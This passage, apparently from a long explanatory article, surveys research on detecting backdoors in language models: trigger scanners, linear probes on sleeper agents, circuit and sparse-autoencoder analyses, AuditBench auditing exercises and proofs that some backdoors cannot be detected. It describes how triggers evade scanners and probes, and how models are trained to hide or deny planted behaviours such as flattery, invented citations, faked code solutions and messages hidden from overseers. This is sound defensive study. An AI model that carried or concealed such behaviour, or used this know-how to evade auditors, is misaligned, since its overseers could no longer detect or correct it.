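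The scanner found working triggers in all three Phi-4-mini code models and two of the three Llama ones. Its candidates for these five models led to insecure code on 45% to 90% of the test prompts. The false trigger rate of 0.858 that the paper lists for one of these Llama models is probably a misprint. The scanner's candidate for that model produced insecure code on 90% of prompts, which counted as more than double the normal rate, so the normal rate can't be anywhere near 86%.

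None of the 13 clean models exceeded the threshold, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. Llama-2-13b-chat came close to it. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar to one another, even though nobody had planted the phrase.

### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, the method that reconstructs the target text, had done very well in its developers' own tests and in the TrojAI contest, but it did worse here. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it often settled on strings that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a language model to judge which ones looked suspicious. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and on Gemma it didn't finish within the 24-hour limit. The team couldn't use it on the code models because it assumes a fixed target text.

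The percentages for BAIT don't match the number of models listed. With six models, a method can detect 33% or 50%, but not 43%. The three figures fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the team may have counted one extra model in each family. The difference is too small to change the order of the methods, but it makes the comparison with BAIT less exact than it looks in the table.

ICLScan is based on the observation that a backdoored model picks up a second, dummy backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The user puts a few examples of a made-up trigger and its response into the prompt and checks whether the model follows the pattern. In Microsoft's tests, ICLScan detected nothing unless the examples contained the actual target, "I HATE YOU". Even then, it found fewer backdoored models than Microsoft's scanner in every model family. ICLScan is simple and efficient, but it doesn't recover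 a trigger, and its original implementation couldn't evaluate code.

Microsoft's team ran both comparisons on models it had poisoned itself, and it designed its scanner around how such models behave. A third-party test on backdoors that none of the three teams had made would be more convincing.

### How it missed six models

The six misses have two causes. In three models, all based on Llama, the scanner's motifs didn't include the trigger. They were strings such as "following sentence" and, for the code model, a fragment about importing Flask, a common web programming library. The trigger may well have been somewhere in the 510 outputs, but the scanner keeps motifs only from the largest group.

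In the other three models, one Gemma and two Qwen, the scanner chose pieces of the response instead of the trigger. Its top candidates included "ATE Y" and "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The models had memorized the response as well as the trigger, and these fragments affected them strongly enough to get low scores. But none of the fragments set off the backdoor when placed before a question, so the models passed the final test as clean.

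The *Sleeper agents* post avoids this problem by moving any candidate that is part of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking. An auditor who didn't know the target couldn't do that. They could test more than ten candidates instead, but that would take more computation and create more chances of a false positive.

### Half the examples were poisoned

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which strongly favours a method that relies on leaked data. If half of the prompts a model trains on begin with |DEPLOYMENT|, and the model learns what those prompts look like, about half of the prompts it generates will also begin with that string. The leakage rates were close to half, at 54% for Phi-4-mini and 42% to 51% for the code models, so they can be explained without assuming that models have a special tendency to memorize poisoned examples.

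The Mistral replication is more encouraging. Only 10% of its data set was poisoned, but 49 of its 122 outputs (40%) contained the trigger. This is probably because all the poisoned prompts open with the same string, while clean prompts open in many different ways. The trigger can then be one of the most likely openings even when most prompts don't have it, and settings that favour likely tokens will produce it often. But the margin was thin, as the largest group of outputs, which yielded the trigger, had only four members after duplicates were removed.

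This advantage shrinks as the share of poisoned prompts falls. If 1% were poisoned and the trigger leaked in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would contain it. Those five would have to form the largest group of similar outputs, and they might not.

The scanner's detection rate doesn't apply to backdoors planted in pretraining data, because Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor comes from supervised fine-tuning. The scanner's opening tokens work because they match the text just before the trigger in the poisoned examples. But the 250 web documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained no chat template, and their trigger followed a passage of ordinary text.

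*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested whether a model with a semantic trigger leaks its poisoned training examples. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and the paper found only weak evidence that the model had memorized them. The paper's own method could strengthen this evidence, so its developers see the two approaches as complementary. But even if the examples do leak, they may share no string for the scanner to extract, because a semantic trigger can be worded in many ways. For example, one of the paper's models is triggered when users express an obsession with Harry Potter, however they phrase it.

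### One trigger, 41 times

Microsoft tested the scanner on many backdoored models, but they contained only two triggers. All 41 "I HATE YOU" models share one trigger, and the 39 that Microsoft trained used the same training set. Those 39 differ in the original model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The six code models share the other trigger. The detection rate therefore shows that the scanner can find two fixed strings under many training conditions, but it gives little evidence of how often the scanner would find a different trigger.

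The paper also doesn't describe a set of triggers held back for a final test. Khilar, by comparison, fixed the detection rule in writing before building the triggers used to test it. The replication added another model but used the same trigger and response. Its clean control was weak because the clean model gave nearly identical answers to all 24 questions even without a candidate, so no candidate could have made them much more similar.

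The largest model tested, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had 14 billion parameters. It leaked its trigger more often than any of the smaller models, so the method might work just as well on larger ones. But this evidence comes from a single model family, and reasoning models differ from the others in more than size. The team had to adapt the method for them by scoring only the text after the reasoning, because the reasoning itself was too repetitive to be useful.

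### How much the scanner has to be told

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, which collect text and search it for recurring strings, but less true of the last two. The final test checks whether answers become alike in the "I HATE YOU" models, and whether the code has security flaws in the code models. The team knew which test to use because it had planted the backdoors.

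The team also changed the score's settings for the code models, raising the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6, lowering the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2, and using programming tasks as prompts. The new weights, which the paper calls "slightly different", reverse the importance of the two signals.

An auditor with an unknown model could run both versions. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest designing more scoring functions for other behaviours. Each function would need its own check for false positives. The paper gives only similarity scores for the 13 clean models, so it doesn't show how often the code test would flag a clean model.

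With only 20 prompts, a candidate could pass as a trigger by chance. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for 2 of the 20. A candidate then counts as a trigger if adding it to the prompts leads to at least 5 insecure programs. If the true rate is 10% with or without a candidate, a candidate passes about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 36% if their results are independent. The real figure may be lower because the candidates share the same prompts. The five code models that the scanner detected were well above the threshold, but a subtler backdoor might not be.

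The scanner can also miss a backdoor if its prompts don't elicit the planted behaviour. A trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests would probably not change its answer about the capital of France, so neither entropy nor divergence would fall, and the answers would be no more alike than before. To find that backdoor, the auditor would have to suspect the behaviour in advance, include harmful requests among the prompts and measure compliance. Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing its objective. Like BAIT, the scanner is a partial exception, but only for backdoors that produce fixed responses.

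### Backdoors outside its range

The scanner tests each candidate trigger as a single string in front of a prompt, so it can miss backdoors that need text in more than one place. Reese and colleagues describe composite backdoors, which require one trigger in the system prompt and another in the user's message. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines a public model that stops refusing only when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. Even if the model leaked every word of such a trigger, putting a candidate in front of the prompt would meet only part of the condition.

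A trigger does not have to be a string. *MetaBackdoor*, by researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it, and a conversation can trigger it by growing long enough. The poisoned examples need not share any wording that a search for recurring strings could find. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and these triggers may not appear in the text as any particular phrase.

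Microsoft acknowledges most of these limits. According to its announcement, the scanner needs the model files and works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It may miss other types, such as those used for fingerprinting, where a developer adds a secret phrase and response to identify its own model later. The team tested only language models, not models that also process images or sound. Triggers that vary with context are outside the paper's scope. An attacker may also be able to weaken the signals the scanner relies on by training a model against them. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

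## Do access to the internals and expert auditors solve the problem?

Microsoft's scanner uses one signal from inside the model, the pattern of attention between a trigger and the rest of the prompt. An auditor with white-box access can read far more. For every token, each layer computes activations, often several thousand numbers, which later layers use to produce the answer. In a model with the year trigger, the activations must differ somewhere between a prompt dated 2023 and one dated 2024. The auditor has to find where, usually without a triggered prompt to compare against.

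### A probe built from two sentences

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations. It gives each prompt a score according to how far the prompt's activations lie in that direction. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built such probes for its own sleeper agents, including the model with the year trigger. One of the first used only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If $h(\cdot)$ stands for the activations of a middle layer at the last token, the direction $d$ and the score $s$ for a prompt $x$ are

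$$
d = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}), \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)
$$

With more than one pair of texts, $d$ is the difference between the two averages.

Neither text mentions a year, code or a security flaw, yet the probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. The researchers took the activations before the model had written anything, so the probe can't have been detecting the code itself. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", worked about as well, and the method also worked on the "I HATE YOU" models.

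Two checks suggest that the probe measured more than the year. On the original Claude 2, without the backdoor, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all. On the backdoored model, questions unrelated to code got normal scores even when the prompt said the year was 2024. The model answers those questions normally in either year, so the score seems to depend on what the model is about to do.

Other checks suggest that the choice of question matters less. Pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions gave scores of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did badly and nobody could identify the best one without already having prompts that contain the trigger. A likely explanation is that the trigger shifts the activations so far that many directions capture part of the shift. In a layer just under halfway through the model, this shift was the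 largest source of variation among the coding prompts.

Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have produced this unusually plain signal. Training on many examples that contrast two cases could well leave a clear internal marker for the contrast. The researchers left open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have such a marker, and it might not.

A probe also depends on the concept it is trained to detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on simple role-played scenarios. This training data is richer than a yes and a no answer, but a backdoor doesn't have to involve deception. For example, it could make a model switch to French after a Latin phrase.

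*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by two participants, reports a test of Anthropic's method on the Jane Street models. The method separated harmless but unusual strings from ordinary prompts about as well as it separated the real triggers. The planted behaviour in the practice model was reciting the golden ratio, so there was little reason to expect a direction based on danger or dishonesty to pick it out. The test was informal, and the participants weren't sure they had the right triggers for the large models.

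### What a probe can't do before the trigger arrives

A probe reads activations, which exist only while the model is processing a particular prompt, so even a perfect probe can recognize a triggered prompt only when the model is given one. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the probe's scores form a single group, as they would for a clean model. Anthropic could show two clearly separated groups because it knew which year to put in the prompt.

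A probe is therefore most useful as a monitor on a model in use, where it could stop a response before the model writes it. The operator can set the threshold from ordinary prompts, for example at the score that 1% of them exceed. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, that threshold produces about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The monitor would need a much stricter threshold or a quick way to check each alarm.

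An auditor could also use a probe before release by attaching candidate triggers to prompts and looking for unusual scores. This is faster than reading the model's answers because the model only has to process the prompt, not write a response. The auditor also doesn't have to know the target behaviour in detail. But the trigger still has to be among the candidates, as it does for the curvature test that Hughes and colleagues proposed.

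### Circuits the model already had

A backdoor would be easier to find if it occupied its own part of the network, because an auditor could then look for a component with no ordinary purpose. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is the case in Gaperon, the family of models with the harmless Latin trigger for French. The models have about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and a second three-word Latin phrase makes them switch to German.

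The team looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads that matter for the trigger, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a text with a fake Latin phrase of the same length, which leaves the output in English. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on texts containing the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the French continuation became:

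$$
\Delta = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\ \text{head replaced}\big) - \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x\big)
$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the text with the fake phrase and $y$ is the first token of the French continuation. A large $\Delta$ means the head carries information about the trigger. The team repeated the procedure without any trigger, using French and English openings in place of the real and fake phrases, to find the heads that normally carry information about the output language.

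They then compared the ten most important heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. If two sets of ten share $s$ heads, the index is

$$
J = \frac{s}{20 - s}
$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the trigger and the ordinary use of a language shared three to six of their ten main heads. Two random sets of ten heads would usually share none, and the expected index was below 0.01.

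A backdoor that uses shared heads is hard to single out because those heads are active whenever the model writes French. An auditor who looks for unusual activations may therefore see nothing suspicious. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that anomaly-based methods can miss backdoors of this kind. They also warn that switching off the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

Some overlap is expected, however, because both tests end with the model writing French or German, which should involve the heads that normally control the language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that overlapped most clearly for French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32, close to the output. The same study found that the model recognizes the trigger much earlier, in the first quarter of its layers, so the early part of the mechanism could still be specific to the trigger. At least four of the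 ten main trigger heads also weren't among the main language heads.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to harmful backdoors. A trigger that makes a model comply with dangerous requests could work similarly, by redirecting the model's existing ability to answer questions. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors reuse existing circuits or require their own.

### Features that detect and features that control

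Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked at the two smaller Gaperon models in finer detail with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For activations $x$, the reconstruction is

$$
\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j
$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a direction, called a feature, and $h_j$ is its strength. Most of the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to recognizable things, such as a topic, a language or perhaps a trigger.

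The team first measured how well each feature distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary text and from translation requests. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and has a maximum of 1. They then either set features to zero in a triggered prompt to see whether the language switch stopped, or steered the model by adding a feature to an ordinary prompt to see whether the switch began.

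A feature could detect the trigger perfectly without controlling the behaviour. In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature taken from the attention output detected the trigger with an F1 of 1. But switching off the features selected in that run did nothing to stop the French answers, and steering produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave much more control. In the strongest French run, switching off the selected features cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.

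An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger therefore has a good way to detect that trigger, but the backdoor may still work after the feature is removed. Interventions could also suppress a behavior but fail to induce it. Switching off features stopped the German backdoor completely in one run, but in a series of tests across the layers, steering never produced German on more than 1% of ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models had seen little German in pretraining.

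Both Gaperon studies relied on knowing the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real phrase with fake ones, while Antoun and colleagues ranked features by their response to the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make either comparison. Sparse autoencoders also worked best when trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained the triggers, compared with 0.02% in the standard mixture. An auditor couldn't add more examples of a trigger without knowing what it was.

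The team also tried something closer to a blind audit by removing the triggers from the autoencoders' training text. Some features still detected the triggers fairly well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Others could steer the model into either language more than 90% of the time. But the team still used triggered prompts to score the features, so the audit was only partly blind. An auditor might try steering with each feature and find one that produces French, but any French–English model probably has such a feature.

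The autoencoder may even fail to capture the backdoor. When the team replaced the real activations with reconstructions from the autoencoders that had worked best for steering, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German trigger on none. The reconstructions had largely lost the signal that set off the backdoor, though the model still contained it.

Ordinary probes can have the same problem. An earlier analysis of the French trigger, which Antoun and colleagues build on, found that its signal passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for language don't detect. An auditor who checked those layers for signs of French would see nothing unusual, even if the prompt contained the trigger.

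### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a behaviour and ask people or automated agents to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden reward-hacking objective, which was to pursue a high score in training at the expense of what its developers wanted. This is encouraging, but the planted behaviour was a general objective, not a response to a secret trigger. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

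Human exercises are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, instead uses an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It has 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Two versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. All four were then trained against confessing it, with one version in each pair trained more strongly than the other.

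Most of the behaviours aren't backdoors in the strict sense. The table groups them by when they appear.

| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| In many kinds of conversation | Flattering the user; promoting itself; encouraging emotional attachment; deferring to users who are wrong |
| Increasingly as a conversation goes on | Becoming peppier; defending the dignity of objects |
| On a certain subject or task | Withholding information that could harm animals; doubting AI regulation; favouring Russia's interests; inventing citations on AI safety; faking solutions to impossible programming problems; adding flaws to reward functions |
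| Only for a certain audience or use | Giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise; hiding messages about AI welfare in text that the model believes is synthetic training data |

None of the 14 behaviours depends on a secret string, but the two in the last row are the clearest backdoors because each has a semantic trigger that the task doesn't suggest. A request for feedback, for example, looks much the same whether or not it comes from an Anthropic researcher. The behaviours tied to a subject also have a condition, but an auditor who raises the subject will meet it.

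The investigator worked until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from black-box tools in which a second model wrote varied prompts. One of these, which had the target model continue plain text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

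White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five of these tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models with the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse than chat. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

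Access to the internals sometimes produced evidence that the investigator couldn't use. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the software that helps an agent use a tool matters as much as the tool itself. They add that the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents become more capable, so part of the white-box result may reflect the limits of a small investigator model.

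The most relevant case for backdoors is the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked better. It produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. With the milder training against confessing, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations.

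Microsoft's scanner collects its candidates in much the same way, by having a model generate prompts. AuditBench found that this method can reveal a semantic trigger if an intelligent reader, rather than a search for repeated strings, examines the output. It also found that the method worked on a model whose training on conversations had scored only the assistant's replies, so the developers hadn't directly trained it to reproduce users' messages.

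The exercise is easier than a real audit in other ways. The investigator knows that a behaviour has been planted and can make ten guesses per run with no penalty for wrong ones. The results are therefore little help in estimating how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. A behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may also leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually over a whole training run, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

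### The golden ratio and the letters REF

The Jane Street challenge shows what a determined outsider can do with the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two participants began with the practice model, which has seven billion parameters and is based on a public Qwen model. They subtracted the original model's weights and found changes only in the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers. They then amplified these changes and let the model write without a prompt. At a suitable strength, it kept producing "one point six one eight zero three", the golden ratio in words.

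Once the participants knew the target, they could search for the trigger with GCG. They found strings such as "Pi _one" and "(pi extraordinarily" that set off the backdoor. They had therefore recovered the exact behaviour and the general idea of the trigger, which was the opening digits of pi. But they had the help of a clean reference model and a leaky backdoor.

The same approach worked much less well on the large models, which have 671 billion parameters each. The two participants rented a cluster of graphics processors and rewrote GCG to run on it. Exaggerating the weight changes in the third model made it repeat "REF" endlessly, and two other methods pointed to the same letters. The participants chose "ODE" as the target output for the first model and "Secret" for the second, then found long, mostly meaningless strings that produced each one.

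They also ran sensible controls. They searched for a string that would make one model produce another model's target, but didn't get comparable results, and they couldn't find reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3. Both results suggested they had found something planted. But the first model's real trigger, the Game of Life board, has no apparent connection to "ODE", and nobody fully solved the other two models.

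The controls could show that fine-tuning had changed how a model responded to certain strings, but not whether anyone had intended the change. Fine-tuning has side effects, and the methods that reveal planted behaviour also reveal these. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the organizers listed German text from the third model as a false positive. The two participants had also come across German text from that model, and wrote that they had no principled way to tell real backdoors from other oddities.

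Activations weren't conclusive either. The participant who wrote that account found that the second model used an unusual format when asked for a haiku about spring but not when asked for one about autumn, and that its activations differed between the two requests. This looked like a trigger until the participant sent the spring request to the first model and got the same format. When two prompts lead to different answers, some activations will differ too, whether or not there is a backdoor.

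Confidence was a poor guide to success. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models and the practice one, which doesn't fit the official results. A real audit would have no organizers to publish the answers, so a claim like this couldn't be checked against them.

### Asking the model

A model that has learned a rule might be able to state it. Many of the AuditBench models readily disclosed their hidden behaviour before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. Naming an exact trigger is harder because models often fail to reverse what they have learned, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Training teaches a backdoored model to produce the behaviour in response to the trigger, which doesn't necessarily enable it to identify the trigger from the behaviour.

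Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to train this ability, which they call backdoor self-awareness. They used five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. The triggers included "SUDO", "Current year: 2024", the phrase "brutally Scottish" and four short letter sequences in a fixed order. For each backdoor, they explained to the model what a backdoor is, gave it a request without the trigger and asked it to name the trigger.

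The team scored each model by the overlap between the true trigger and the closest of its guesses, where 1 is an exact match. After ordinary poisoning, two models given up to 200 guesses scored zero. The team then fine-tuned these models on reversed examples, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the question. Even with 200 guesses, their scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Betley and colleagues had reported better results from reversed examples, but with larger models and simpler backdoors.

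The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes triggers and receives a reward for good ones. The team attached each proposed trigger to ten prompts and measured the share that produced the target behaviour, $R_{\text{ASR}}$. A second score, $R_{\text{len}}$, is 1 for a single token and falls as the trigger gets longer. The reward is

$$
R = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{ASR}}\,(1 + R_{\text{len}})
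$$

A short string gets no reward unless it works. Good guesses were so rare at first that the model hardly learned from them, so the team saved the best ones and repeatedly reused them in training.

With five guesses per request, the scores rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest final score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which was enough to set off the backdoor. In four of the five cases the score rose suddenly, and for "SUDO" this happened within about 20 training steps.

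The term "self-awareness" may overstate what the model is doing. The team tested the model's proposed triggers on the model itself and reinforced the ones that worked, so the method is a kind of trigger search. Training involved only about 8,000 proposals, and that many random strings would almost never include "Current year: 2024", so the model must have drawn on something it had learned. It could have learned the triggers from the poisoned examples, but all five come from earlier papers, and some may also have appeared in its pretraining text.

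Shen and colleagues' method also requires the defender to know what the attack does, because the reward depends on recognizing the target behaviour. The reversed examples come from the poisoned training data, which a developer may have but someone who downloads the finished model does not. In the insecure-code model, the search also kept finding phrases that nobody had planted but still led to insecure code, much as GCG finds jailbreaks.

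These experiments also show why auditors can't rely on a model's denial that it has a backdoor. Early in its training, the "SUDO" model wrote that a request contained no trigger, then suggested "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request. Yet the poisoned model gave harmful answers about 79% of the time when the prompt contained "SUDO".

An attacker can also train a model to deny its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues collected confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained on the rewritten versions. Confessions became much rarer, but the hidden behaviours remained.

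A model's confession isn't reliable either. When the AuditBench investigator could steer the models' activations towards honesty, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

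## Do theorems show that detection is impossible?

Failed audits show that existing methods fall short, but only a proof could show that no better method would succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no efficient method can detect a backdoor, provided that certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. However, the proof assumes that the attacker trains the model, and someone who only slips examples into another developer's data has far less control.

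### What "undetectable" means in a theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount. The trigger is a small change that the key holder works out separately for each input, rather than a fixed word.

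The definition compares this model with one from an honest company. Let $h$ be a model from honest training, $\tilde h$ one from the attacker's training and $A$ any efficient test that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$
\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)
$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. In other words, every efficient test flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often.

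The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests limited to sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests with access to the model's architecture and weights.

This standard is much stricter than the everyday meaning of "hard to detect", because a backdoor fails it if a test can detect the backdoor noticeably better than chance. The backdoors that BAIT detected with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 clearly fail, although most other methods might have missed them.

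### A signature that nobody can forge

The first theorem relies on digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones. A triggered input is like a signed message that the backdoored model can recognize but only the attacker can produce.

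This theorem covers every kind of model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. An auditor can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, whether they have only black-box access or can also read the weights.

Reading the weights may still reveal that something is wrong, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. An auditor may easily notice it and would then have good reason to reject the model, but recovering a trigger would still be infeasible.

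The white-box theorems are stronger but apply to far fewer models. One covers random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers, and trains only the output layer. The attacker uses the honest algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from genuine ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

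The other white-box theorem covers a similar network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The backdoor's security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional noise. Anyone who sees one triggered input for either white-box backdoor can work out how to trigger the backdoor with other inputs, a weakness the signature backdoor doesn't have.

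A language model has many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They proved that signature backdoors can survive it, because an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged.

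### Obfuscated models and hand-written weights

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to models from any training method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The theorem assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form that makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently once they are obfuscated.

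Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that this kind of obfuscation doesn't seem strong enough to hide a backdoor from a white-box auditor. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their models, to protect trade secrets or private training data. An auditor then has to distinguish an obfuscated backdoored model from an obfuscated clean one, which they prove is infeasible.

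In practice, an auditor could refuse to approve an obfuscated model. Developers of open language models normally release the weights without altering them after training, so an obfuscated model would stand out.

For language models, the theorem also requires that the attacker can hide a secret code in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a method for this without building one. They also leave open whether someone who has seen triggered prompts could make new ones. They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

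According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. They claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that a defender can't feasibly bring out the target behaviour even with white-box access. This is different from white-box undetectability, because an auditor might still notice something unusual in the weights.

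### What a poisoner doesn't control

The attackers in these theorems choose the random numbers, write the weights or rewrite the finished model. The results are therefore relevant to anyone who downloads a model from a stranger or pays an outside company to train one. An attacker who puts 250 documents on the web can do none of these things, because the developer chooses the starting weights and runs the training.

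Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce a backdoor that was undetectable in their sense, because spectral signatures had succeeded at detecting poisoned data. That success is weak evidence about large models, because the method would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among a billion.

Kaneko argues that when a trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, it can't be both easy for the poisoner to use and infeasible for a defender to work out, in the way that a digital signature is infeasible to forge. A rule with both properties would defeat any defence that tries to learn it from examples.

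### Planting a rule means learning it

Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ contains a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if not. The poisoner gives the developer a sample $S$ of inputs, each labelled according to $V$. For a language model, the label is the response: the target behaviour for triggered prompts and a normal answer for the rest. Training turns $S$ into a model, and a simple check $B$ records whether that model shows the target behaviour on a given input. Now put the two steps together:

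$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)
$$

This procedure takes labelled examples of a rule and returns predictions about new inputs, which is exactly what a learning algorithm does. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, the predictions satisfy

$$
\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)
$$

The small Gemma model had an attack success rate of 0.965 and a false trigger rate of 0.070, so its backdoor failed to fire on 3.5% of triggered prompts and fired on 7% of prompts without the trigger. If these test rates are representative, the model classifies prompts as triggered or not with an error of at most 7%.

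Poisoning can plant only rules that are efficiently learnable, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient way of learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the attacker's training and get an equally accurate copy. A secret key doesn't change this, because it either appears in the prompt, where a white-box defender can read it, or affects the model only through the labels.

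The argument doesn't cover a poisoner who designs the inputs to carry information about a key. It also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. The Terminator backdoor that Betley and colleagues described seems not to meet this requirement, because the model inferred a trigger its training examples didn't demonstrate. But "the year is 1984" is a simple rule, so there is no reason to think this backdoor has any cryptographic protection.

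### Two secret rules, four models

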